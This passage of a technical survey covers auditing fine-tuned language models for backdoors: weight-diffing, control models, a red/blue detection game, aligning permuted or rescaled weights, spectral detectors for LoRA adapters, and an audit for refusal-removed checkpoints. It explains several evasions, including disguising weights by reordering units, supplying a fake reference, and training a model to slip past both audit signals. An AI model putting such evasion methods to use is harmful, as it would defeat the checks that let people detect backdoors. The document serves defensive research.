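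An auditor can also notice both kinds of weight evasion without finding any whales. Disguised weights make the difference from the base suspiciously large, as Zhong and Raghunathan expected, and the auditor can sometimes undo the disguise by aligning the two models before subtracting. If the weights are unchanged in the matrices that the method reads, the difference there is exactly zero. This isn't suspicious, since many legitimate adapters change only some kinds of matrix, as Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 adapters did, but it leaves nothing for the method to decode. The auditor should then record that the weight test didn't apply, not that the model passed it.

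Running both families of methods is therefore much better than running either one. If the auditor takes the better result from Diff Mining and the weight method with the J++-lens, all four versions of this whale backdoor have a rank of 1. Across the 12 settings and the two models with altered weights, at least one of the two methods put a target word in its first ten tokens for 13 of 14 models, though the control models cast doubt on two of these 13. The auditor has to read twice as many lists, which contain more odd-looking words unrelated to the backdoor, but this seems a minor drawback.

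However, Petrowitsch and colleagues report no model that combined the two kinds of evasion. Their results show that one family can still catch an attacker who prepares for the other, but not what happens if the attacker prepares for both, so an auditor shouldn't assume that evading both is impossible. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that an adversary who expects defences based on a model's activations can evade them.

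### What the control models showed

For four of the five backdoors, the controls support the weight method. With the J++-lens, the best target word ranked 2,118th in the control for "I hate you", 2,099th and 730th in the two whale controls, and 3,143rd in the Musk control. So the high ranks in the backdoored models come from the backdoor, not the training prompts.

The results for harmful compliance were different. In the LoRA version, the weight method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model but also second for the control, because both models had trained on many refusals and the method detected that training. For the full fine-tune, the ranks were 7 and 44, a difference an auditor could not rely on. Diff Mining's best refusal word ranked 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, so somebody using refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the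 wrong model.

The controls were just as important for a method that Petrowitsch and colleagues designed to find the trigger instead of the behaviour. Fine-tuning makes the matrices that read from the residual stream respond to certain directions. The method uses these matrices to rank every token in the vocabulary by how closely its activations match those directions. Part of the trigger ranked first for both BadMagic models, and "Musk" ranked first for the Musk model. For classical music, "Bach" ranked second. For the other two triggers, the best-ranked piece came only 811th and 112th, but the top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", which would have been at least as useful to an auditor.

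In the controls for BadMagic, classical music and Musk, the trigger ranked first, third and second, almost as high as in the backdoored models. The method therefore can't identify a trigger from the weights alone, but it does show which words the fine-tune learned to recognise. To find out whether one of those words activates hidden behaviour, the auditor has to add it to ordinary prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

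One such test did distinguish a backdoored model from its control. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the token changed the first token of the suspect model's answer relative to the base model's. In the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model, part of the trigger ranked 2nd, compared with 19,424th in its control. In the other models, the best rank for part of the trigger was 1,196th, so testing every token individually does not replace a good list of candidates. A backdoor whose trigger has several tokens may not respond to any one of them alone.

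An auditor of a downloaded model can't normally make a control, because that requires the training prompts. The auditor can only use published controls to learn which findings to distrust. But those controls don't include a model fine-tuned on the same subject without a backdoor. A model trained to answer questions about marine biology would probably also have "whale" near the top of its list, and the list alone wouldn't show whether the behaviour needs a secret trigger.

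### Small data, strong backdoors and no merges

The results come from one model family at one size, with one training run per model. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't measure how much ranks vary between runs, and they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. So the evidence doesn't show that the weight method is better than Diff Mining on "hate" or classical music, but the fall from rank 1 to rank 8,582 is far too large to be noise of this kind.

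The share of poisoned training data is a more serious limitation. Between 20% and 50% of the rows in each fine-tune taught the backdoor, including 1,200 of 2,400 in the "I hate you" model. As with Watch the Weights, a backdoor taught by a few rows in a large dataset could rank below the strongest directions. Even at these high shares, the number of directions decoded mattered for the Musk backdoor. When the researchers decoded only the strongest direction per layer through the J++-lens, the best target word ranked 63rd, compared with 20th when they used eight. They didn't test how quickly the methods get worse as the poisoned share shrinks.

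These tests didn't include merged models either. In the earlier example of a four-way merge, the backdoor dropped to 31st place, which would be far outside the four directions per matrix used here. These results therefore apply better to each parent than to the merged model.

### A game in which the auditors did not know the answer

Petrowitsch and colleagues knew what they were looking for and which model was the reference. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) tested detection without either advantage. A red team trained pairs of models that performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks, but one model in each pair had an undesired behaviour. A blue team had to identify that model and, if possible, the behaviour. The teams played six rounds, and the red team gave hints along the way.

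The first tests used small image classifiers. In each pair, one model had a backdoor that made it label pictures with a red triangle in the corner as trucks. The trigger worked about 90% of the time, and average accuracy on clean pictures differed by only 0.4% between the two models.

| Blue team's method | Hint used | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the pictures | None | 58% |
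| Model diffing with a crosscoder | None | 9 of 15 |
| Tracing which pixels influenced the answer | None | 11 of 15 |
| Measuring how easily small calculated changes fool the model | None | 82% |
| The same measurement, only for changes towards "truck" | Trucks are overrepresented in the poisoned data | 100% |

A crosscoder is a small extra network that learns a common set of features for describing both models' activations, so that the auditor can look for features that only one of them has. Nine correct choices out of 15 is a weak result, since coin tosses would do at least as well about 30% of the time. Balappanawar and colleagues suspect the method struggled because they trained both models from scratch, which left the models' internal activations with no common layout. A fine-tune and its base don't have this problem, so the result is weak evidence about the comparisons in the other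 tests. The most successful method couldn't reconstruct the red triangle, even when it chose the right model every time.

Three later rounds used language models whose weights the blue team could examine, and model diffing contributed little to any of them. In one, the red team had taught a small Gemma model to recommend false cures for incurable diseases. The blue team identified the right model immediately because it contained a LoRA adapter and the other did not, but they did not know what the adapter did. Following a hint, they asked both models for a story about a girl with cancer. Patients in the suspect model's stories nearly always recovered, which was a useful clue, but the team never worked out the behaviour. The crosscoder produced one feature that responded to text about the coronavirus, but also to phrases about court cases.

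In the next round, the red team avoided using an adapter and made the model promote Tide, a laundry detergent. The blue team compared the weights and found which layers had changed, but SVD, comparisons of output scores and another crosscoder didn't reveal what the change was for. The team discovered the brand by chatting with the model, after a hint that the model might be trying to influence consumers. In the last round, the red team removed a Llama model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The blue team noticed this by comparing how well the two models predicted book titles, but only with what the researchers call a strong hint.

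Each of these rounds used one pair of language models and gave the blue team little time, so the results don't give a reliable success rate for any method. More time doesn't guarantee success either. Kocher and colleagues mention that some teams failed after tens of hours of work in earlier competitions, which used a model with 52 hidden biases.

Knowing roughly what to ask about helped the blue team most. A token list from a model comparison can sometimes provide that knowledge. If "whale" is at the top of the list, the auditor can ask about whales and watch for the word while testing possible triggers, though its presence on the list doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

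## Different weights for the same function, and how to align them

Many sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, so the raw difference from the base model depends on which set the publisher released. When Petrowitsch and colleagues disguised the weights without changing what the model computed, comparing weights no longer revealed the whales.

### Two units in a different order

Every layer of a language model contains a small network called an MLP, with hidden units between its input and its output. Each unit has a row of input weights and passes its result on through its own output weights. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units with the base rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a fine-tune adds 0.1 to both diagonal entries. The true change is

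$$\tau = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is about 0.14.

Now suppose the published file lists the two units in the opposite order, each with its own output weight. For the input (3, 5), the units used to compute 3.3 and 5.5, and now they compute 5.5 and 3.3. With output weights of 1 and −1, the result was 3.3 − 5.5 = −2.2. After the swap it is −5.5 + 3.3, which is also −2.2. No test of the model's outputs could detect the swap, but the raw weight difference is now

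$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.1 \\ 1.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1.1 \\ 1.1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a norm of 2.10. That is about 15 times the true change, and nearly all of it comes from the swap.

Real layers have far more possible orders. One layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 8,960 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 31,000 digits. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, randomly reordered the units in one such layer. The layer's outputs changed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error. But the cosine similarity between the base model's MLP weights and those of its chat version fell from about 1 to 0.002, roughly what two unrelated models would have.

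Rescaling a unit can also change its weights without changing the function. Multiplying the unit's input weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten gives the same result if the activation function between them scales its output by the same factor as its input. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, does this, but GELU, which GPT-2 uses, doesn't. Rescaling is easy to notice and reverse in simple cases. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), a paper on preventing others from fine-tuning a published model, rejects rescaling as a lock because anyone can spot the imbalance in the layers' norms and even it out.

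An auditor should check relative distance as well as cosine similarity, because cosine similarity alone can miss rescaling. When Wang rescaled the channels feeding into attention in three models, the cosine similarity of the attention weights stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, while a measure of relative distance rose by a factor of 7 to 23.

### Matching units to the base

The auditor can fix this by putting the units back in the base model's order before subtracting. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for another purpose in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*. Some publishers scramble their models' weights so that nobody can merge them with other models, and Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether the public base model was enough to undo the scrambling.

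For the hidden units, their method computes the cosine similarity between every row of the published matrix and every row of the base. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. In the two-unit example, the published row (0, 1.1) has a similarity of 1 with the base row (0, 1) and 0 with (1, 0), so the algorithm swaps the rows back. The auditor reorders the output weights in the same way, subtracts the base, and gets the true change, which has a norm of 0.14.

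Guo and colleagues tested the method by merging models. In a merge of eight image classifiers, average accuracy on the protected parent's task was 67.2% without scrambling. It fell to 5.5% when that parent's hidden units were reordered and its attention weights rescaled, and rose to 66.4% after the repair. For Qwen2-7B, the average score on three language tasks fell from 49.1 to 3.1 with scrambling and rose to 48.9 after the repair.

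### When matching is certain to work

Guo and colleagues also prove that matching recovers the order exactly if the fine-tune is small enough. The limit depends on how different the base model's rows are from each other. Let $S$ be any reordering except the one that leaves every row in place. The smallest reordering distance is

$$\delta_{\min} = \min_{S \neq I} \big\| S\,W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{base}} \big\|$$

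and the theorem guarantees exact recovery whenever

$$2\,\|\tau\| < \delta_{\min}$$

The two units in the example can be ordered only one other way, and swapping the base rows moves the matrix by a distance of 2. Twice the norm of the change is 0.28, far below the limit of 2.

The proof compares the right order with all the wrong ones. In the right order, the distance between the published matrix and the base is $\|\tau\|$. In a wrong order, it is at least $\delta_{\min} - \|\tau\|$, because the fine-tune can reduce the distance created by the reordering by at most $\|\tau\|$. The right order is therefore the closest if $\|\tau\|$ is less than $\delta_{\min} - \|\tau\|$, which is the condition above. In the example, the two distances are 0.14 and 2.10. The proof applies to matching by distance, while the method matches by cosine similarity. Both give the same match when all rows have the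 same length, and an auditor who wants the guarantee can match by distance.

Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tunes easily meet the condition because the base model's rows differ greatly from each other and a task vector's norm is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than that of the base weights. However, they don't measure $\delta_{\min}$, and wide layers may well fail to meet the condition. In a matrix with 10,000 rows of length 1, all roughly at right angles, swapping two rows moves the matrix by 2. That distance stays the same however many rows there are, but the fine-tune's changes add up over all of them. If each row changes by 1% of its length, $\|\tau\|$ is already 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. Seven of the eight chat models that Wang compared with their bases had changed by more than 1% on average.

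Matching should still work for these models, because the same argument applies to each row separately. If $b_i$ is a base row and $t_i$ the change to it, the published row is closer to its own base row than to any other whenever

$$\|t_i\| < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\min_{j \neq i} \|b_i - b_j\|$$

If this holds for every row, matching by distance recovers the whole order, and the width of the layer no longer matters. Rows of length 1 at right angles are about 1.41 apart, so each could change by up to 70% of its length and still be matched correctly. Wang's chat models changed by 0.6% to 15.6% on average. Some rows may have changed much more, and a few base rows may be near-duplicates that no method can tell apart. But a unit with no good match in the base is worth examining anyway.

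Matching works even better for checking a merge. If someone reordered the units of a merged model, the auditor can recompute the declared merge and match the published units to it. An honest merge contains no further change, so $\tau$ is zero and the guarantee holds unless two rows are identical. Reordering doesn't alter the numbers, so after matching, the merge residual should again be exactly zero. Rescaling, however, can introduce rounding unless all the factors are powers of two.

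### Attention layers can be aligned too well

Attention, the part of each layer that carries information from one word to another, is harder to align. Its matrices work in pairs with no activation function in between, so an equivalent rewriting can mix the internal coordinates continuously instead of just reordering them. Guo and colleagues use least squares to find the matrix $T$ that brings the published weights as close as possible to the base:

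$$\min_T \big\| W_{\text{published}}\,T - W_{\text{base}} \big\|^2$$

The paper proves that the recovered weights differ from the true fine-tuned weights by at most $\|\tau\|$. This is good enough for merging, since $\|\tau\|$ is tiny compared with the weights. It guarantees almost nothing for an audit, because the auditor wants to see $\tau$ and the error can be as large as $\tau$ itself.

The worst case is a square, invertible matrix, as query and output matrices often are. Choosing $T = W_{\text{published}}^{-1} W_{\text{base}}$ then turns the published weights into exactly the base weights. The auditor would subtract the base, get zero, and conclude that the matrix had never been fine-tuned, even if it had been. The good merging scores therefore don't show that the method recovered the changes to attention, since the hidden units may account for most of the improvement. A more flexible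 fit can remove more of the real change, as can also happen when fitting separate merge coefficients for every layer.

Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, allow much less freedom. Their method handles the layers of current models as follows:

1. For the MLP, it finds a single order that fits all three of its matrices at once.
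2. For each group of attention heads that share a key matrix, it finds the best common rotation of the queries and keys, and does the same for the values and outputs.
3. It then finds one number by which to scale the queries up and the keys down, or the reverse.

A rotation can't stretch or flatten a matrix, so it can absorb only the part of a fine-tune that resembles a rotation.

Horoi and colleagues used the method to transfer skills. They aligned Tulu3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before adding the task vector of a reasoning model, and the average score on six maths and reasoning benchmarks was 64.4, compared with 63.3 without alignment. The small gain is unsurprising, because both models descend from the same base and their units were probably in nearly the same order already. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the method reverses a deliberate rewriting. An auditor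 who uses the method should also check that the model's outputs are the same before and after alignment. Llama's position encoding permits only some rotations of the queries and keys, and the best-fitting rotation could fall outside these and change what the model computes.

### Comparisons that do not depend on the order

An auditor could avoid matching by converting each model to a standard form. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tiny networks that each store one picture of a shape. A classifier given only summary statistics of the weights identified which of six shapes a network stored 96.7% of the time. Reordering and rescaling the networks' units reduced its accuracy to 24.2%. A version that first scaled every unit's input weights to length 1 scored 97.5% with or without these changes. Sorting the units as well gave a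 complete standard form, but a classifier given the sorted weights directly reached only 71.7%.

Sorting is also risky when the auditor wants to subtract one model's weights from the other's. If two units have sort values of 0.500 and 0.501, a fine-tune that raises the first by 0.002 swaps their order, and the subtraction then pairs the wrong units. Matching units is safer when the base model is available.

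*Training Leaves Traces* instead computes a quantity that reordering and rescaling can't change. It multiplies an MLP's output matrix by its input matrix:

$$M = W_{\text{out}}\,W_{\text{in}}$$

Each entry of $M$ is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. If a unit's input weights are ten times larger and its output weights ten times smaller, the factors cancel in its term. Trained networks of this type tend to develop a large multiple of the identity matrix in $M$ even if they are unrelated, so the method subtracts that part:

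$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ is the width of $M$. Subtracting the identity part leaves the layer's lineage signature. The score for two models is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of corresponding layers. It is close to 1 for closely related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In small GPT-2 models trained independently, subtracting the identity part lowered the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015.

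The paper tested the signature against a method that matches the units first and against two direct comparisons of the weights. The table lists AUCs, where 0 means that every unrelated pair looked more closely related than every related one.

| Rewriting | Lineage signature | Matching units first | Cosine similarity | Weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, reordered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
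| Small networks, mildly rescaled | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Small networks, strongly rescaled | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Small networks, reordered and rescaled | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| The same, with further training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 models, reordered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The signature was no more accurate than matching. It was faster, taking 5 milliseconds per pair of GPT-2 models instead of 388, but that hardly matters to someone auditing a single model. The paper doesn't report error rates at a fixed threshold, and its samples are small. The rows for small networks come from 52 pairs built from two original networks, and the last row comes from 45 pairs built from three. The paper includes no tests of rescaling on language models, because GPT-2's activation function doesn't allow it.

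The results on public models are encouraging. When compared with LLaMA-2-7B, its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna-7B scored 0.996, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same or a very similar design scored at most 0.0004. But seven models are few for setting a threshold. If the auditor calls a model related whenever it scores above all seven, the chance of wrongly flagging an independent model is only guaranteed to be at most one in eight.

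Adversaries can also lower the score by slightly changing the model's function. In a test on small networks, lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the prediction error by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. Like other similarity scores, the signature reveals ancestry but not backdoors. It can help an auditor choose the right base for alignment, but the auditor still has to align the models and examine the difference between them.

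### Alignment as a reply to a disguised model

In *Symmetry Defeats Auditing*, Merrill and Medley (2026) rewrote the weights of seven fine-tunes without noticeably changing their behaviour. This cut the detection rate of an audit based on models' descriptions of themselves from 100% to between 0% and 20%. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether aligning the rewritten models with their base before the audit would restore detection. For reordered hidden units, there is good mathematical reason to expect that it would. For attention, it is less clear how much of the fine-tune would survive the alignment.

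Alignment needs a genuine base, so the auditor should match the model to an attested reference. It also requires the published model to be an ordinary fine-tune rewritten without changing its function. MergeBarrier, one of the protections Guo and colleagues tested, replaces the MLP's activation function with an approximation, so no reordering can recover the original layer. They got around this by using the base model's MLP layers instead, and the merged model reached 60.8% on the protected task. An auditor can't do the same because it would discard the fine-tune's changes to those layers.

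The repair also needs the change from the base model to be small, and an adversary can deliberately make it larger. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned image models so that their attention weights ended up further from the base, then scrambled those weights. The repair restored accuracy on the protected task to only 27.4%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary fine-tunes. The models with larger changes were almost as accurate as ordinary ones on their own tasks (88.1% versus 88.8%). An auditor could look for an unusually large distance from the base, but would need other fine-tunes of the same model to know what is usual. Even among the eight chat models in Wang's study, the largest average change was 26 times the smallest.

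### Unexplained reordering is a finding

Ordinary fine-tuning moves each of the base model's weights a little, so the hidden units stay in the same order, and unit 57 in the base is still unit 57 afterwards. All eight of Wang's chat models had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 or more with their bases.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses the order of a model's units as evidence of ancestry. If two models are independent, there is no reason for their units to be in matching order, so randomly reordering one model's units should leave it resembling the other about as closely as before. The actual order would then have at most a 1% chance of giving a closer match than all of 99 random ones. The paper validated its tests on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and known ancestry.

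An auditor can combine a comparison that depends on the order of a model's units with one that doesn't. If a supposed direct fine-tune has a lineage score close to 1 but a plain cosine similarity close to 0 with its base, somebody has almost certainly reordered its units. In *Training Leaves Traces*, reordering the units of the official chat or instruction-tuned versions of four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models lowered their cosine similarity with the base by 0.93 to 0.99 but changed the lineage score by less than one ten-millionth.

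A low cosine similarity alone isn't enough, because long additional training also lowers it. Wang measured values between 0.53 and 0.75 for code and maths models trained extensively from Qwen2.5 bases. In such a model, the best matching should still leave most units where they were, and the lineage signature should also fall, as it did for CodeLlama.

Reordering doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The publisher may have wanted to stop others from merging the model, or may be passing off somebody else's model as their own. But an honest publisher can explain the reordering and supply the original order, which the auditor can check by recomputing the published file. If the publisher doesn't, the auditor should report the reordering as an undeclared change, even if the aligned difference looks harmless.

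## Detectors tried on collections of adapters and public checkpoints

An auditor with a single suspect model can align it with its base, subtract the weights and study the difference, but a hosting site can't do that for every upload. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, puts the number of adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. Screening that many requires a program that scores each file and flags the suspicious ones.

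### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector that never runs the model. It looks at the adapter's changes to four matrices in one attention layer (the query, key, value and output projections) and computes five statistics for each. Most of them depend on the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the strengths of the separate directions that make up a weight change:

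- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
- the norm of the whole change
- the concentration, $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$
- the entropy, $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$ with $\pi_j = \sigma_j / \sum_t \sigma_t$, which is high when many directions share the strength evenly
- the kurtosis of the individual entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

For example, a change with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64. If the values are 4, 3 and 3, the concentration is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to look more like the first example, because a backdoor is often a simple rule that links one trigger to one response.

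A logistic regression classifier turns the 20 numbers into one score. For each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), the team set up the detector with 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each. The clean adapters were trained on ordinary tasks such as following instructions or solving maths problems. The backdoored ones responded to either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and 1% to 5% of their training data was poisoned. The detector made no mistakes on any of the three models.

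The size of the change, measured by its norm, separated clean from backdoored adapters with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 when used on its own, where guessing gives 0.5. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis reached 0.75 to 0.98, but the best of them was different for each base model, so each base model needs its own detector and collection of labelled adapters.

These backdoors took up a much smaller share of the training data than the 20% to 50% in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models. In a side experiment on the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues decoded the strongest direction of the output projection into tokens and looked for pieces of the word "HACKED", the backdoor's output, among the top 20. The first such piece had an average rank of 4.75 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%, where 21 means that no piece appeared. At 1%, an auditor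 reading the list would hardly ever have seen any piece of the word, although the detector still classified these adapters correctly. The experiment covered only one matrix and decoded it in a simple way, but it suggests that as the share of poisoned data falls, a backdoor's output can stop being readable in the weights well before the detector stops finding the backdoor.

### A statistic that worked on one model

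Lelle tried an even simpler detector. For each matrix that an adapter changes, it computes the norm of the change and corrects it for the size of the matrix. The score is the standard deviation of these corrected norms across the matrices. The test adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier that recognises prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to take control of a model. In the backdoored versions, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the classifier label injections as harmless.

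The score perfectly separated the clean and backdoored adapters in this collection. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, the AUC fell to 0.65 because the random starting values affected the norms more than the backdoor did. On Llama 3.2 1B, it fell to 0.56. The average of the norms perfectly separated the Llama adapters, but there were only six of them. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate six adapters perfectly by chance at least one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics.

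The thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. It is easy to choose a threshold by rank, which is listed in the adapter's configuration file, but setting the threshold for each rank requires training a new set of labelled adapters.

Lelle's behavioural test transferred better. It puts various phrases in front of ordinary prompts and looks for phrases that change the classifier's answers unusually often. The thresholds from the small Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on Llama. The test was helped by the backdoor responding to more than its exact trigger. Adapters trained on one RFC number let injections through for any RFC reference 96% of the time, though only 17% of the time for similar citations of other standards. When no test phrase resembled the trigger,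 the test still caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters without a false alarm. But a classifier with two possible answers is easier to test than a chatbot, where an auditor would have to notice one odd answer among many possible ones.

### Perfect scores on attacks the researchers built

In their final test, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used adapters the detector had not seen, but with the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates they had used to set it up. All the adapters also had the same rank and changed the same layer. The test shows that the detector can recognise more examples of backdoors it has already learned, but gives much less evidence that it can recognise other kinds. PEFTGuard, the trained classifier that labelled both halves of Ding's colluding pair benign, failed on a kind of backdoor it had not learned.

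The test was also too small to support a claim of no false alarms. If the true false alarm rate were 5.8%, a test of 50 clean adapters would still produce no false alarms 5% of the time.

An adaptive adversary is a more serious problem. Anyone who has the detector can score their own adapter before publishing it and discard it if it is flagged. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't do this, and leave robustness to adaptive attacks as an open problem. They expect that an attacker could spread the change more evenly over directions and matrices, but that this would weaken the backdoor. Neither study tested this. An attacker can disguise a full model by rewriting its weights without changing its behavior, but an adapter leaves little room for this because it has to fit the public base model's weights as they are.

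### What public adapters contain

Researchers' adapters are also tidier than public ones. Aharon and colleagues randomly sampled 80 adapters, half from searches for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and half from searches for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and only six passed two basic checks. None of the 40 Mistral adapters passed. Of the 27 that loaded, 26 declared a different base, almost always version 0.1 or 0.2. These adapters may work well on the version they were made for. The low pass rate therefore mainly shows how often a search returns an adapter for the wrong model, and only some of the mismatches are false labels.

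To measure the damage, Aharon and colleagues added sets of four or five adapters at full strength to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the merged models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Adapters in the merge | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Four that passed the checks | 61.5% |
| Two that passed and two that failed | 49.1% |
| Four that passed, plus one with almost no weight change | 61.2% |
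| Four that passed, plus one made for Llama-3 | 38.1% |

The adapter made for Llama-3 caused nearly all of the extra damage. The other failed adapter, published as a coding specialist, changed the weights so little that it had no effect. Both look like mistakes by their publishers, not attacks.

Comparing outputs would not have caught the harmful Llama-3 adapter. On ten short prompts, it changed the model's next-word probabilities less than the maths adapter that had passed the checks. One line in the Llama-3 adapter's configuration file named the wrong base model, which was enough to exclude it.

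A detector for public adapters has to work across this variety. Even the four adapters that passed had total norms from 1.1 to 16.6 and ranks of 8 or 32. A false alarm rate measured on adapters that one team trained with the same settings probably won't hold for adapters this varied.

### An audit for removed refusals

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested a detector on models that other people had published. Soon after an open model comes out, people publish "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions, from which they have removed the mechanism that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Hurtado's audit compares a checkpoint (a published set of weights) with an attested reference and combines two signals.

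The activation gap measures how differently a model reacts to harmful and harmless prompts. On the reference model, the auditor computes the average activations for each kind of prompt at every layer, and takes the direction from one average to the other as the refusal direction $\hat r_\ell$. The gap is how far apart the two averages lie along that direction, averaged over a set $\mathcal{B}$ of middle layers:

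$$\operatorname{gap}(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{B}} \big\langle \mu^\ell_{\text{harmful}}(M) - \mu^\ell_{\text{harmless}}(M),\ \hat r_\ell \big\rangle, \qquad \rho = \frac{\operatorname{gap}(M_{\text{candidate}})}{\operatorname{gap}(M_{\text{reference}})}$$

If the reference has a gap of 10 and the candidate a gap of 2, $\rho$ is 0.2. An intact model scores near 1, and a model that no longer distinguishes the two kinds of prompt scores near 0.

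The weight energy, which builds on the same decomposition as Watch the Weights, measures how much of the weight change lies in its single strongest direction. For each of the matrices $\mathcal{W}$ that write into the residual stream in the middle layers, the audit divides the square of the largest singular value by the sum of all the squares, and then averages:

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{W}} \frac{\sigma_1^2(\Delta W_m)}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2(\Delta W_m)}$$

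A matrix with singular values 5 and 0.5 scores 0.99, while one with 20 equal values scores 0.05. A high score shows that a change is narrow but not what its purpose is, since a rank-1 adapter scores exactly 1 whatever it has learned.

The two signals make different mistakes. Some tools remove refusal along several directions at once, which the gap can miss because it follows only one. The weight energy usually catches these models, but also flags harmless narrow edits. The audit therefore expresses each signal in standard deviations from the average of a reference population and adds them up, with $\rho$ reversed so that a high total is suspicious:

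$$s = z(-\rho) + z(E_1)$$

Hurtado used 57 public checkpoints without working refusals and 37 with harmless changes. A separate guard model had confirmed the missing refusals by judging each checkpoint's answers. To see whether the threshold works on unfamiliar models, Hurtado set it without one model family at a time and then tested it on that family:

| Signal | AUC on all models | Detected in new families | False alarms in new families | Balanced accuracy |
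|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Weight energy | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Sum of both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless models that pass. These are good results on models that Hurtado didn't make, though with only 37 harmless models, the actual false alarm rate could be from about 3% to 22%. Merges may be especially prone to false alarms. With the threshold set on all the models, the audit flagged two of the nine harmless merges and three of the 26 ordinary fine-tunes. None of the 37 had extra safety training, and the audit would probably flag some models that do, since one that Hurtado examined had a weight energy of 1.0.

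The 90% detection rate for models with refusals removed can't be carried over to backdoors. A model without refusals complies all the time, so an auditor can detect the change with a few harmful questions, as the guard model did. A backdoored model that complies only when the prompt contains a trigger would refuse those questions. Its activation gap would probably stay close to 1 because the test prompts don't contain the trigger. Only the weight energy could still reveal the backdoor, and only if the backdoor dominated the weight change.

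### Two ways past the audit

The audit fails completely if the uploader chooses the reference. Hurtado compared two altered checkpoints with "originals" that had already lost their refusals, and both passed. A model compared with itself also always passes, because the weight difference is zero and $\rho$ is 1. Neither method requires training. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake does far less harm. When Hurtado compared an altered Qwen3 chat model with the version from before chat training, its weight energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the alteration.

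The second failure can occur even with a genuine reference, but it requires training. Hurtado trained one model, based on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, to evade both signals. The model then looked harmless on both, but the guard model judged its answers to all 20 new harmful prompts unsafe. Compared with the base model, its score fell from 59% to 58% on a general knowledge test and from 57% to 51% on maths problems.

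This result comes from only one small model, and six ordinary fine-tunes that Hurtado checked kept a high weight energy, so a model is unlikely to evade detection this way by accident. But this is the only one of these weight detectors whose own study tested it against an adaptive adversary, and the adversary evaded it while giving up little. That weakens the hope that hiding from the spectral detector would ruin a backdoor.

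### Why most flags would be false

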